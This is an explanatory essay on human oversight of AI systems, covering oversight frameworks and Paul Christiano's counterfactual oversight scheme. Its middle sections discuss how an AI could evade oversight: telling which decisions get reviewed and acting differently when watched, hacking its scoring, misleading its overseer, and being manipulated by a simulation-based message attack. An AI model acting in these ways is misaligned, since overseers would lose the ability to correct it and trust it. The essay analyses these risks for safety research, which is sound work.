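# Human oversight of AI systems: what it requires and what its absence means

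## What human oversight is and how it can be missing

Human oversight of an AI system means that people monitor the system and can intervene to prevent harm. The overseer is the person or group with this job, such as a radiologist who checks a diagnostic program's report on a scan, or an operator who watches a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard and can halt them. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight for high-risk systems, and most major frameworks for governing AI treat it as essential, as Baum, Kiener and colleagues note in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026).

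Alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what the people it acts for want, is separate from oversight. A system can be well aligned even if nobody oversees it, and an overseer who can stop a badly aligned system can limit the harm it does. Baum and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI agents, systems that pursue goals by acting and do more than answer questions. Alignment, as they use the term, shapes how an agent responds to reasons, while containment limits what it can do, whatever its dispositions, through sandboxes, restrictions on network access and hand-offs to a human.

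In practice one human often serves both purposes, because a correction that stops a bad action also provides information about what people wanted. Removing the human from a decision might therefore make alignment harder, or it might leave alignment unchanged and make its failures more dangerous, depending on what the human was contributing.

### A working definition

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), by Gaube, Langer and colleagues, defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. The work, by twenty researchers from fields that include computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, grew out of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in the summer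 of 2025. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues collected the seminar's results in *Challenges of Human Oversight*.

Human oversight has to be deliberate, so an organisation must designate its overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure. A colleague who happens to notice a wrong output does not count. The work is often divided among several people. In the paper's medical example, an AI tool searches CT scans of the head for acute bleeding and scores how probable it is. A radiologist corrects the report for one patient. A clinical safety officer looks for patterns of false alarms and missed bleeds across many patients, and a governance committee can restrict the tool to certain patient groups. All of them help oversee the same tool, although the officer may never examine an individual scan. Interventions range from changing one report to suspending the tool for the medical indications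 affected.

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harms less likely and less severe. They distinguish three levels of success, each more demanding than the last. The first is handover, in which a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. This works only if she already understands the situation. The second is error detection, which requires her to notice inadequate behaviour and decide whether to override it. The third is synergy, in which she overrides the wrong outputs and keeps the right ones well enough that she and the system together do better than either could alone.

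That last level guards against a person overriding a correct output, which adds an error to the process. The evidence that people reach it is weak. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, describe the research as mixed. Operators have caught automated systems' errors in some cases, but critics point out that nobody has shown how to reliably combine a human and a machine so that the pair outperforms either alone.

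### Gates and switches

Defining oversight does not settle where the human stands in the process. Engineers and lawyers speak of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop", often without clearly distinguishing the two. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) replace these spatial terms with a causal test based on what happens if the person contributes nothing.

When a human is in the loop, the process cannot produce a decision without her contribution. When she is on the loop, the system produces decisions by default, and she can prevent, modify or override them. The difference matters most when the human is away, because the first kind of process stops producing decisions while the second continues.

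A human on the loop can act at different times. In synchronous oversight, a person watches in real time and can step in at once. In asynchronous oversight, a person reads daily logs or weekly audits and then adjusts or retrains the system, which changes its future behaviour but comes too late for the decisions in the log. In anticipatory oversight, a person sets the system's constraints and permissions before it acts, and revises them later in light of what it did. Every designer constrains what a product will do, so to avoid calling every designer an overseer, Baum and Laux count someone as on the loop in this way only if the system is already in service, the constraints concern a particular deployment, and the person can revise them.

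Their worked example is a self-driving car. The car asks the driver to confirm each lane change, so the driver is a gate for that decision. It picks routes around traffic by itself, but the driver can overrule it as it does so, which makes the driver a synchronous switch for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, but if the driver can adjust the system's sensitivity or trigger distance beforehand, the driver is an anticipatory switch for braking. The example contains no asynchronous overseer, but a fleet manager who reads the week's braking records and has the software retuned would be one. Because the human role differs from one decision to another, asking whether the car has a human in the loop is useful only if the question specifies the decision.

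Researchers disagree about when humans should oversee AI agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that humans should supervise agents during execution, because reviewing finished outputs misses many errors and no test before deployment can cover every sequence of actions an agent might take. Baum and colleagues think that supervising individual actions in real time defeats the purpose of having an agent. They imagine a research-group leader whose agent handles dozens of pieces of her correspondence an hour. If she approved each reply, she would be back to making every decision individually, but if she looked only at weekly totals, she would miss much of what she cares about. They propose that the human set the terms in advance, including the conditions under which the agent must stop and ask, so that real-time intervention is the exception.

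Baum and Laux depart from common usage by arguing that oversight is always a switch role. In their view, a person who must click "approve" for every decision, and does so without judging any of them, is in the loop but is not an overseer. An overseer must be systematically prepared and able to monitor consciously and intervene, so as to reduce the risks substantially. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term more widely. It counts approval checkpoints as a form of human oversight, alongside on-the-loop monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight, though it acknowledges that people cannot approve every action in a long chain. The wider usage is more convenient because a conscientious approver plainly does some overseeing, but Baum and Laux are right that a required click is poor evidence of oversight.

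### Four conditions

Sterz and colleagues name four conditions that a person in one of these positions must meet for her presence to reduce risk: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. We can vary one of their examples, a factory robot with a stop button, to show each condition failing while the other three hold.

A supervisor needs four things to stop a robot's arm from hurting a worker. Causal power is the ability to change what the system does, or its effects. The supervisor lacks it if they see the arm swinging towards the worker and hit the stop button, but the button is disconnected. Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what would avert the harm. The supervisor lacks it if the button works but a machine blocks their view of the worker. Self-control is the ability to decide on any available course of action and follow through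 with it. The supervisor lacks it if they see the danger and want to stop the arm, but freeze. Fitting intentions are the wish to carry out the role properly. The supervisor lacks them if they let the arm move because a stoppage would cost the shift its bonus.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together are what moral responsibility requires, and that an effective overseer is one who is morally responsible and also has fitting intentions. An overseer without working controls is therefore neither effective nor to blame, but organisations may blame them anyway. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports a legal scholar's worry that the overseer will become a "liability sponge", someone who absorbs responsibility for failures that nobody in that position could realistically have prevented. Gaube and colleagues describe the same danger as an illusion of control, in which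 people have responsibility but lack agency.

This framework is useful for sorting cases, but it does not predict how often oversight will fail. Its conditions come in degrees, and the authors deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" open, because a stop button may be enough for a robot and irrelevant to an admissions tool. The working group on definitions in Langer and colleagues kept all four conditions, while the summary of a talk at the same seminar listed three, with "control and power" together. The main sources are also not independent of one another, because Kevin Baum co-authored the working definition, the gate-and-switch distinction, the four conditions and the account of anticipatory oversight. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most writing on the subject is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking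 tasks.

### The ways in which oversight can be absent

Combining the causal positions with the four conditions gives a list of ways oversight can be missing. This list is not a published taxonomy. Baum and colleagues have a taxonomy of failures, but it covers only anticipatory oversight and sorts failures into specification, translation, compliance and inspection failures.

Human oversight is most plainly missing when a process has no role for a person. If nobody can adjust the car's braking, before or after the event, then no person is a gate or a switch for braking. A system that has an overseer can still have such gaps. A group at the Dagstuhl seminar considered a remote overseer who is responsible for a fleet of vehicles in a given area but does not watch them continuously. The vehicles escalate critical situations to her, and she can choose a route or put a vehicle into a safe state.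 The vehicle makes time-critical decisions itself, so no person oversees a sudden swerve.

A person may also be assigned to oversee a system without having the power to influence it. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to influence the system. With agents, the problem is often that a control works but comes too late. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stop switches and rollbacks may be ineffective when an agent's actions are irreversible. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, make the same point about approval requests that appear after a payment has gone through or a message has been sent.

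They also looked at how much the public can learn about such controls. Of 63 public documents on agent systems, 46 of them research papers, 37 clearly showed that the system keeps monitoring traces. Only 6 clearly showed where a checkpoint sits, and 2 showed how to recover from a wrong action. The sample was hand-picked, and the figures measure only disclosure, since developers may have controls they do not describe. The figures still suggest that outsiders can more easily learn that a system keeps records than whether anyone could have stopped it.

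A person can also hold the position of overseer without the knowledge it requires. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a study of 36 people who oversaw AI agents writing code. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, while their success at finding defects varied substantially. An overseer's activity and confidence are therefore not reliable signs that she knows what she needs to know. What she can know also depends on the level at which she reviews the agent's work. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves an agent's high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a single command.

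Oversight that looks sound on paper can fail because the overseer lacks time or attention. A few seconds may be too short to understand a warning, and if an override is available only for an instant, the overseer may not manage to use it. Attention fails more slowly, as when Sterz and colleagues describe a fleet of autonomous vehicles so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Shi and DiFranzo note that constant requests for approval produce fatigue and superficial consent. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this worse as systems improve. When a system is nearly always right, it is reasonable for the overseer to turn to other work, but then nobody is watching when a rare error occurs.

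The remaining way a human overseer can fail is by being able to do the job but unwilling to do it. The extreme case is malice. An overseer of university admissions who, out of racism, overrides the system whenever it ranks people of color highly creates the harm the role should prevent. Ordinary incentives probably matter more. A hiring manager who must both find the strongest candidates and guard against unfairness may find that the second duty gets in the way of the first. An overseer who has to file a report after every override may let a doubtful output pass, and productivity targets can reward her for accepting outputs quickly.

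In the last kind of absence, the system predicts what its overseer would say and acts on the prediction instead of asking her. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano called one such arrangement a human in the counterfactual loop. By the causal test, she is no longer part of the decision, because the system doesn't wait for her and she isn't watching it. Human oversight is also absent under the working definition, because a prediction of what she would say does not monitor the system or intervene on her behalf.

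Still, if the system accurately forecasts what the overseer would decide, it does what she would have told it to do. Baum and colleagues use a test from the philosophy of meaningful human control, under which a system "tracks" a person's reasons if it would behave differently were those reasons different. A good enough predictor can pass this test, because if the overseer changed her mind, the forecast would change and so would the action.

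Their correspondence agent declines meetings for the leader of a research group, and each refusal has a sound reason when taken alone, such as a slot already taken or an unfamiliar name. But students tend to ask at short notice, so the refusals fall mostly on students who want supervision, a pattern the leader would reject as soon as she saw it. A system that predicted her answer to each request separately could be right every time and still produce this pattern. In their account, she remains an overseer because she inspects what the agent has done and revises its instructions. It is less clear whether a person who could correct a system but seldom does, because it acts on accurate predictions of her decisions, is absent or is overseeing it from further away.

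## A system that predicts its overseer and rarely consults one

Paul Christiano's *Human in counterfactual loop*, a post on the website Arbital, discusses autonomous systems that trade assets, operate heavy machinery or fight wars. Under the approach it describes, a system asks its human overseer about a tiny share of its decisions. In every decision, including the ones she never hears about, the system does what it predicts she would have told it to do.

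The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, recommended $50,000 for the project while Christiano was at the University of California, Berkeley. A grant from the institute also supported *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, where he developed the idea. ("AI control" was his name then for what researchers now call alignment.) *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), the institute's posted summary of the project, presents the arrangement as a middle course between real human control, which becomes more limiting and more expensive as AI improves, and no oversight, which may leave a system pursuing the wrong goal. A system that does what its operator would have told it to do might be as safe as one under real human control and as efficient as one with no oversight, provided that it doesn't cause harm by predicting her wrongly.

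### The coin and the prediction

In a hypothetical warehouse, 5,000 robots each make 2,000 decisions a day, ten million in all, about what to fetch and which aisle to use. One robot has found a shortcut through an aisle where a worker is repairing a conveyor belt. In Christiano's arrangement, the robot would decide whether to take the shortcut as follows.

1. The system flips a biased coin, which comes up heads with a probability of 0.001%, or once in 100,000 flips.
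2. If the coin comes up heads, the system sends the overseer the relevant context, such as a map of the aisle and the camera images, and asks for her feedback. If it comes up tails, the system asks nobody.
3. Whichever way the coin falls, the system predicts what feedback she would eventually give if it came up heads.
4. The system uses this prediction as if it were her actual answer. If it predicts that she would tell the robot to wait, the robot waits.

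The overseer's real answer can arrive long after the robot has moved. So even when a case goes to her, the robot can act on the prediction of what she would say, and her answer then helps improve the predictor. The predictor has to forecast what she will say given that the coin came up heads, and Christiano points out that any useful predictor can answer conditional questions like this. The predictor also never needs superhuman ability, so he expects good enough predictors to exist by the time AI is broadly as capable as people.

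The system predicts its overseer mainly because she doesn't have time to review every decision. If she spent 15 minutes on each of the ten million decisions, the warehouse would need 2.5 million hours of review a day, or more than 300,000 people working eight-hour shifts. The robots would also have to stand idle until she answered. If she sees only a few cases, she can spend as long as she needs on each, and her answers may be better than if a robot were waiting for them. Having so few cases could also make it practical to replace her with a committee. Christiano even mentions putting a democracy in the loop, though he concedes that this would raise some practical issues.

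Christiano keeps the overseer, instead of relying on written instructions for the robots, because people can rarely state all of a system's goals in advance. His example is a trading system told to buy any asset whose price it expects to be higher tomorrow. That rule doesn't account for the possibility that someone has frozen the asset, or that buying it may be unethical or illegal. A system that predicts its overseer can catch such cases even if nobody listed them, because she would object to them if she saw them.

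### Why the coin must be unpredictable

Christiano compares the arrangement with ordinary machine learning in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, also on Arbital. In supervised learning, a system trains on examples that people have labeled with the right answers before it goes into service. This can go wrong if the world changes after training, or if the system picks up a pattern that held only in the examples. For instance, if every worker in the warehouse's examples wore a high-visibility vest, the predictor might learn that the overseer objects to driving near vests, and a visitor without one would then be in danger.

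The coin flip deals with both problems because the examples come from the system's actual work for as long as it is in service. People choose which decisions to label only after the system has made them, so any decision might become an example. Christiano argues that there can then be no noticeable difference between the decisions people review and the ones they don't, and that a system that behaves well on the reviewed decisions must also behave well on the others.

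This works only if the system can't tell which decisions will be reviewed. If the warehouse reviewed every decision whose serial number ended in five zeros, it would still review one in 100,000, but the system could learn to be careful only with those, and the overseer would never see the others. The system could also identify randomly chosen cases if, say, the cameras saved sharper images whenever a case was going to her. Present-day models can pick up on such cues. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study done with OpenAI, found that models sometimes recognize that they are being tested and sometimes behave differently when they do.

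Christiano doubts that engineers will ever need cryptographically secure random numbers to pick their training examples. He uses the strict version to check that a robust solution with fairly low overhead exists for extreme cases, assuming that people will find something easier for ordinary ones.

The guarantee is also statistical. An overseer who reviews 100 decisions a day for a year and finds no fault in any of the 36,500 can be 95% confident that the system's error rate is below about one in 12,000. A system that makes ten million decisions a day could still make more than 800 bad ones each day within that limit.

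An unpredictable coin isn't enough if the system can influence the answers it is learning to predict. Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, identifies Christiano's scheme with the counterfactual oracle, a design for question-answering systems. In a few random cases nobody reads the oracle's answer, and an automatic process scores it against what happens. Dai stresses that the system's output must not influence the label it is scored against. In the warehouse, the overseer could see the aisle, the worker and the load, but she should give her answer before she learns which route the robot chose. Otherwise a predictor could improve its score by making its choices look persuasive.

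*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) warns of a subtler leak. If nobody will read an oracle's answer but people put the same question to a second oracle, the first may anticipate what they will do after reading the second's answer. An overseer who settled her hard cases by asking another copy of the warehouse system would create a similar loop. The paper also notes that the answers people read are only as good as the scoring of the answers they don't read. So in Christiano's arrangement, if the overseer rushes through her hundred cases, the predictor learns to forecast rushed answers and applies them to all ten million decisions.

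### Why consult anyone

Christiano would still consult the overseer in one decision out of 100,000, even if the predictor is good enough to replace her in the rest, because consulting her gives the predictor a real event to forecast. A more capable predictor might not need real consultations. Its designers could ask it to predict what a person would say if trained to oversee the system, even if that person never did the job. Christiano assumes real consultations because that is the more conservative choice.

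He gives two reasons why the rate of consultation can't fall to zero. The first is that overseers need practice, since one whom the system calls once a century may have forgotten her job. He considers this a weak constraint because it applies to the person, not to each machine. One overseer can stay in practice by reviewing a few decisions a day from a warehouse of thousands of machines.

The other reason to consult the overseer is to collect training data. A sophisticated predictor needs less of it because it can learn from indirect evidence. If it has heard someone say "Please be careful with those boxes", it can forecast that she would object to a plan that involves dropping them, even if nobody has dropped a box before. A weak predictor may have to ask often, although many similar systems can share the answers so that each asks less.

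Consulting the overseer too rarely may also make her answers less reliable. *humans get different counterfactuals*, a LessWrong post about related designs, warns that relying on very improbable events is risky because of how people may react to them. A person who sees something nearly impossible happen may conclude that her whole understanding of the world is wrong, and act strangely. This isn't much of a problem in the warehouse. Each robot's coin comes up heads only about once in 50 days, but the overseer hears from some robot a hundred times a day, so consultations are routine for her. The problem would be greater with a single system that made a few important decisions a year, because its overseer might wait thousands of years for her first consultation.

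### What a hundred reviews a day can miss

Consulting the overseer on 0.001% of ten million daily decisions means about 100 consultations a day. At 15 minutes each, they take 25 hours, or the work of about three full-time reviewers. That is very little labor for overseeing 5,000 robots, and it supports Christiano's view that effective oversight may take fewer resources than it seems to.

Suppose the robots face a choice like the one in the conveyor aisle ten times a day. The chance that any of these choices goes to review on a given day is about one in 10,000, so the overseer will see one about every 27 years. By then the robots will have made the choice roughly 100,000 times. There is a 69% chance that she sees none in the first ten years. To see one a week, she would have to raise the review rate for all decisions to about one in 70, which would take some 4,500 full-time reviewers.

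The robots may endanger someone fewer than 100,000 times. From everything else it has learned about people, the predictor may correctly predict that the overseer would tell a robot to keep away from someone lying under a conveyor belt, but the reviews won't show whether it does. Random sampling measures a system's average behavior well but is poor at finding rare failures, which may do most of the harm in a warehouse.

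The obvious remedy is to choose which decisions people review. *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, a Future of Life Institute profile (Kumar, 2016), quotes Christiano as saying that researchers can pick the decisions on which feedback would most reduce their uncertainty. His example is a phone that alerts its owner to a calendar event during a call. The phone has never done anything comparable and can't tell whether the alert was welcome, so it sends a record to an evaluator, who might spend hours on a decision that took the phone a second. The weakness of this method is that the machine's own uncertainty determines what people see. If the predictor is confidently wrong about the conveyor aisle, no one reviews the case. It would therefore be sensible for the warehouse to review the uncertain cases in addition to those chosen by the coin.

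*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) formalizes a related idea. Its imitator starts with many models of the human and updates the weight of each as it observes what she does. Before acting, it finds the lowest probability that any model with enough remaining weight assigns to each possible action. It takes each action with that probability and asks the human with the remaining probability.

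Suppose two models remain. One gives a 90% chance that the overseer would say "wait" and a 10% chance of "go", while the other gives 70% and 30%. The imitator takes the lower probability for each answer, 70% for "wait" and 10% for "go". These add up to 80%, so it asks her with the remaining 20% probability. If the models agreed, it would not ask. Her answers gradually rule out the models that predict her badly, and the imitator asks less often.

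An experiment tested this in a simulated travel agency, where the imitator learned to request restaurants for three clients. Each client wanted a particular mix of features and would quit once it was clear that the requests didn't match it. The imitator began with about half a million models of the employee it was imitating. Over 20 runs, it asked her for help an average of 487 times per run, or in about 4% of the roughly 12,000 requests, and no client quit.

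They also proved two general results. First, if θ is the probability that the imitator asks at a given step, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most |A|α⁻³(24/w + 12). Here |A| is the number of possible actions, w is the weight that the imitator gave the true model of the human at the start, and α sets how improbable a model must become before the imitator ignores it. The imitator may never stop asking, but its questions must become rarer for the sum to stay finite. Second, with high probability, an event that would be extremely unlikely if the human always acted herself stays unlikely when the imitator acts. Unlike earlier formal work, this result doesn't assume that the learner can start over after a mistake, which matters in a warehouse where an injury is permanent.

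But the bound on questions is very loose. With two possible actions, a w of one in a thousand and an α of one in 100,000, it is about 5 × 10¹⁹. Since θ³ cannot exceed 1, this bound places no limit on how often the imitator asks during the warehouse's first 13 billion years. The travel agency did far better than the bound suggests, but it was a toy example designed to fit the method.

A more serious limit is that the proofs assume one of the models the imitator starts with matches the true human, which Cohen and colleagues concede is unrealistic in many contexts. If none of the models captures how the overseer would react to a person under a conveyor belt, they can all make the same wrong prediction, and the imitator will then act without asking.

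### Does removing the human make alignment harder?

Two of Christiano's claims together imply that taking the human out of most decisions changes little. One is about the errors such a system can make, and the other is about whether it cooperates with oversight.

He argues that with a strong predictor, any failure is either a failure of prediction or one that would also have happened under human oversight. This is close to being true by definition. If the robot correctly predicts what the overseer would say and acts on it, it does what she would have told it to do. She might have been wrong, but consulting her wouldn't have prevented the mistake. It might even have made things worse, since the predictor can forecast what she would say after hours of thought, while a robot that had to wait for her would need an answer in seconds.

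Christiano claims less for weak predictors. Such a system may make mistakes that a human would catch, but he thinks its failures won't come from having different preferences from hers. He also proposes a test of a system's judgment. Its developers would record the circumstances of some decisions, have people deliberate about them at length, and then check whether the AI or a human better predicts the outcome of that deliberation. If the AI does, the case against letting it decide becomes much weaker.

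But "a failure of prediction" can cover almost anything. Dai suggests that a system that can only approximate a person might predict something that resembles a human but has values no human holds. A weak predictor could then fail in the way Christiano thinks it won't.

Even rare errors in predicted approval can matter a great deal if the system searches for plans that score well. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) notes that the results can be very bad when an agent's reward departs, even rarely, from what its designers want. Predicted approval can have the same problem. A robot that compares thousands of routes and takes the one with the highest predicted approval is more likely to pick a route whose predicted approval is too high than a robot that chooses at random.

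The system predicts the feedback it will eventually receive, which is normally the overseer's opinion but doesn't have to be. Dai describes a system that predicts a hostile government or another AI will take over the source of its feedback, and starts giving the answers that the new controller would reward. Christiano lets the feedback arrive long after the decision, which is convenient for the overseer but leaves more time for someone to interfere with the feedback.

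His other claim is that using a prediction in place of the human adds little to what can already go wrong, because oversight of any kind needs a system that will "go along with it". A flexible system with a reason to cut people out would have many opportunities to do so even if a human approved every action. The warehouse system, for example, could send the overseer a misleading map or tamper with the code that carries out her answers. So its designers must either make this impossible or, as Christiano thinks more likely, build a system with no motive to do it. The communication channel, the human's understanding and the code that responds to her can already fail, and prediction adds the predictor to that list. He adds that oversight that takes little human effort can cover the details of a plan and the actions by which a system might cut people out.

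I think Christiano is right about motives, because a system that intends to deceive its overseer is dangerous whether she sees all of its decisions or only one in 100,000.

But some points of failure can do more damage than others. If one human reviewer misjudges an aisle, another may judge the next one correctly, whereas all 5,000 robots repeat the predictor's mistake until a relevant case happens to reach a person. Still, nobody will hire 300,000 reviewers, so the warehouse's realistic options are predicted answers, fixed rules or hurried approvals, and predicted answers may well be the best of these.

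Random reviews also can't reveal a system's motives. In the comments on Dai's post, Christiano suggested treating the risk that a system hacks its own scoring as a problem of inner alignment, which means getting training to produce a system that pursues the objective it was trained on. Dai then compared two systems that training might produce. One tries to match the overseer's label, while the other tries to get a good recorded score and would hack the scoring if it could. They behave identically in every training case where no hacking occurs, so the reviews can't distinguish them. Developers face this problem with or without a human in each decision. Without one, fewer people are watching when the second system gets a chance to hack the scoring.

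Both claims cover what happens up to the moment of decision, not correction afterwards. If a robot injures the worker in the aisle, people in the warehouse will notice, but the coin takes no account of injuries, and the arrangement has no way to report the accident to the overseer. When she does find a bad decision, her answer improves later predictions but doesn't undo earlier ones. The warehouse could easily fix much of this by sending her every accident report and searching its logs for similar decisions whenever she finds a fault. Making a robot stop when told to is a separate problem, because predicting her approval doesn't give her a way to halt it.

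Responsibility is missing too. Christiano comes closest to discussing it in a digression on autonomous weapons. He argues that his arrangement would fairly answer the usual human-rights objections to them if the system had passed his test of judgment, and he worries more that such weapons would make killing cheap and low-risk. But some people object to autonomous weapons because they want a person to answer for each death, and an accurate forecast doesn't provide that person. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is responsible only if she had power over the outcome and knew enough about it. An overseer who never saw the case had neither. The people who built the system and chose to deploy it are better candidates for responsibility.

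### Whether she is a gate or a switch

By Baum and Laux's causal test, the overseer is neither a gate nor a switch for the decision at hand. Even when the coin sends her a case, her answer may come too late to change the decision.

She has some influence over later decisions because her answers retrain the predictor, much as an asynchronous overseer retrains a system after reading its logs. If she reviews her cases carefully and the predictor learns from them, she acts as this slower kind of switch for the system's general behaviour. She is a weak switch, though, because a coin flip determines which cases she reads and she can't follow up a suspicion. If the designers ask only what Bob would have said, the system has neither a gate nor a switch, because Bob has never seen the warehouse.

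Other versions of the idea give the human a larger role. The imitator that Cohen and colleagues describe lets her make the choice whenever it consults her, so those decisions can't go ahead without her. The same is true in an example of Christiano's, where the human does the task herself 1% of the time.

### The simulation objection

That example comes from *Of simulations and inductive definitions*, another Arbital post, in which Christiano raises a strange objection to his own proposal. A system carries out tasks by predicting what its user would do and doing the same. This seems safe because the system won't do anything she wouldn't do herself, but it may come to assign a high probability to being inside a simulation where someone else has taken her place.

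Suppose the system manages the user's computer and receives a message with instructions to run a program, P. According to the message, P creates N copies of the system, each starting from its exact current state. Whenever a copy would consult a human, another program answers instead, and if the copy asks about this message, the answer is to run P. According to the message, there is also a small chance, ε, that a similar attack has already succeeded and P is already running.

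The real user would throw the message away. But for a copy inside P, "the human" is the attacker's program, which would run P. The original and the copies have the same evidence, so the system can't tell which it is. If it imitates whoever would answer its question, the probability that it runs P will equal the probability it assigns to being a copy. This is circular, because the more likely the system is to run P, the more copies it should expect to exist.

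Let p be the probability that the system runs P. The probability that P runs, either from this decision or from an earlier attack, is q = ε + p − εp. Christiano describes two ways the system might estimate its chance of being a copy. It could compare the expected number of copies, qN, with the one original, which gives p = qN/(qN + 1). Or it could multiply q by N/(N + 1), its chance of being a copy if P runs, which gives p = qN/(N + 1). It might also disregard simulations, in which case the attack fails.

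He concludes that both estimates put p close to 1 once N is greater than 1/ε, but the second needs a much larger N, because it works out to p = εN/(1 + εN). If ε is one in a million, a million copies give a p of only 0.5, and it takes 100 million to reach 0.99. The first estimate is much easier to exploit, since a thousand copies give a p of about 0.999. The attack therefore depends heavily on how the system reasons about copies of itself, which the system's designers may not know.

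Christiano offers five replies, ordered roughly from least to most promising in his view. Developers could train the system on many computers but keep only the copy on one "real" machine, so that it learns to expect to be on that machine. He thinks this is probably not a very good idea, because an attacker could simulate the whole training process, including the real machine. Developers could instead write the overseer's judgment into a program, perhaps by emulating a brain, so that the definition of the right answer no longer depends on anyone outside. But if that program took too much computation to run often, the system would still have to guess its output, and an attacker could influence the guess.

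The third reply is that the few systems that consult a human could pass their corrections on to the others. If a million systems received the message at once and each consulted a human 1% of the time, about 10,000 would get a correction. At the originally proposed rate of 0.001%, only about ten would. Dangerous actions would have to be slow enough for the corrections to arrive first, and Christiano admits that a world organised like this feels "unreasonably precarious".

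A second system, a watchdog, could also decide when to call the human. It would notify her whenever it estimated more than, say, a 0.0001% chance that she would judge an action to be a critical failure. Even if it assigned a very high probability to being in a simulation, it would still call her as long as it left a one-in-a-million chance that it wasn't. The watchdog would also help with the conveyor aisle by flagging dangerous decisions whether or not the coin selected them. The drawback is false alarms. If it flagged one ordinary decision in a thousand, the warehouse's overseers would have 10,000 extra cases a day, or 2,500 hours of work.

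Christiano puts most hope in understanding how the system reasons. A user who reads a suspicious message doesn't wonder whether she is real, and a system that imitates her shouldn't consider whether it is in a simulation. Its designers would let it know that simulated copies of it might exist, but build it so that this knowledge doesn't change its behavior. He wrote that he saw no reliable way to rule the problem out, though he expected that people in the future would probably find one. He would be surprised if the problem proved central to alignment, partly because it should show up in fairly weak systems long before it could cause a catastrophe.

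Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject a related argument that Christiano made in 2016. In his argument, a predictor gives weight to the hypothesis that distant intelligent beings are producing its data. These beings would imitate the human record faithfully until a well-timed "mistake" let them seize influence over our world. Cohen and Hutter reply that this hypothesis is more complicated than it needs to be. The beings would have to pick our world from some range of worlds worth exploiting, and a predictor could explain the same data more simply by assuming that it came directly from that range, without the beings.

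This is a good reason for a predictor to give the beings little weight, but it doesn't answer the message about P, because an attacker with enough computing power could really make the copies. Cohen and Hutter also argue more generally that an imitator that took control of humanity and let it die out would be a very poor imitation of any human, and that training strongly penalizes poor imitation. But the penalty is strongest for the kinds of cases that come up in training. If the user never received a message like this one when making decisions herself, nobody will have checked that the system would disregard it.

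## A machine that computes a person's considered judgment

The warehouse robots predict what their overseer would say after 15 minutes of thought. Some questions need far more thought, and people can't answer many of them well until they have answered others. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, another of his Arbital posts, Christiano imagines having a very powerful predictor and asks what he should use it to predict. He proposes a definition, exact enough to turn into a program, of the best judgment a particular person could reach. A machine that could compute this judgment would use it to answer "What should the machine do?" and then act on the answer.

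Christiano admits it is far from clear what the "right" answer to a question is. He would settle for a very good answer, because a machine much more productive than any group of people could then help design a better machine.

### An answer that further thought would not change

How long a flight takes depends on the weather, the congestion at the destination and the competence of the crew, which depends on each of its members. Someone predicting the arrival time would do better if she could first learn the right answer to each of these smaller questions, and Christiano's definition lets her do so.

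Questions and answers are files on one computer, each no larger than a gigabyte. J is a function that reads a question and immediately returns an answer. The person has a few days to answer a question, Q. She can write programs, run experiments, consult a friend and call J on any question as often as she likes. Christiano calls her final answer Rᴶ. He assumes the same person, surroundings and few days for every question, so only Q and J vary.

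So far J could be any function, even one that returns nonsense. But Rᴶ should be at least as good as J, because she can call J and then improve on what it returns. Christiano says J reflects her considered judgment if J = Rᴶ. J then returns, for every question, the answer she would reach after days of work with access to J, so more reflection of the same kind would not change its answers.

This looks circular because her judgment about one question depends on her judgment about others, which may depend on the first. Christiano uses Brouwer's fixed point theorem to show that at least one J satisfies the equation, provided that J can randomize its answers.

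Brouwer's theorem applies because J can be represented as a table with a row for each question, a column for each answer, and in each cell the probability that J gives that answer to that question. The table is finite because there are finitely many possible gigabyte files, though their number has about 2.4 billion digits. The person's work turns any such table into another one, the table of her own answers. She can call J only a limited number of times in a few days, so a slight change in J's probabilities changes hers only slightly. Any mixture of two tables is also a table. Brouwer proved that a continuous process that maps a set like this to itself leaves at least one point unchanged, and here that point is a J with J = Rᴶ. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find such a J or establish whether there is only one.

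### Chess, a contradiction and an echo

The equation settles some questions more fully than others. In Christiano's main example, the person has to decide whether White can win a game of chess from a given position. Suppose White has two legal moves. After the first, Black can take White's last pawn, leaving only the two kings on the board. After the second, Black has two possible replies, and White can checkmate after either.

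The person only has to look one move ahead. When it is White's turn, she lists the possible moves, asks J whether White wins from each resulting position, and answers "yes" if J returns "yes" for at least one. When it is Black's turn, she answers "yes" only if J returns "yes" for every resulting position. In a checkmate or with two bare kings, she answers from the board. The condition J = Rᴶ requires J to match her answer in every position. It therefore forces J to be right about finished positions, then about positions one move earlier, and so on back to the start. Only one J meets this condition, and it is correct.

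The same method works for any computation that fits in a gigabyte. She carries out one step and asks J for the result of the rest. In chess, pieces can move back and forth forever, so she can include a limit on the remaining moves in each question. Every question she asks J is then closer to the end of the game than the one she is answering.

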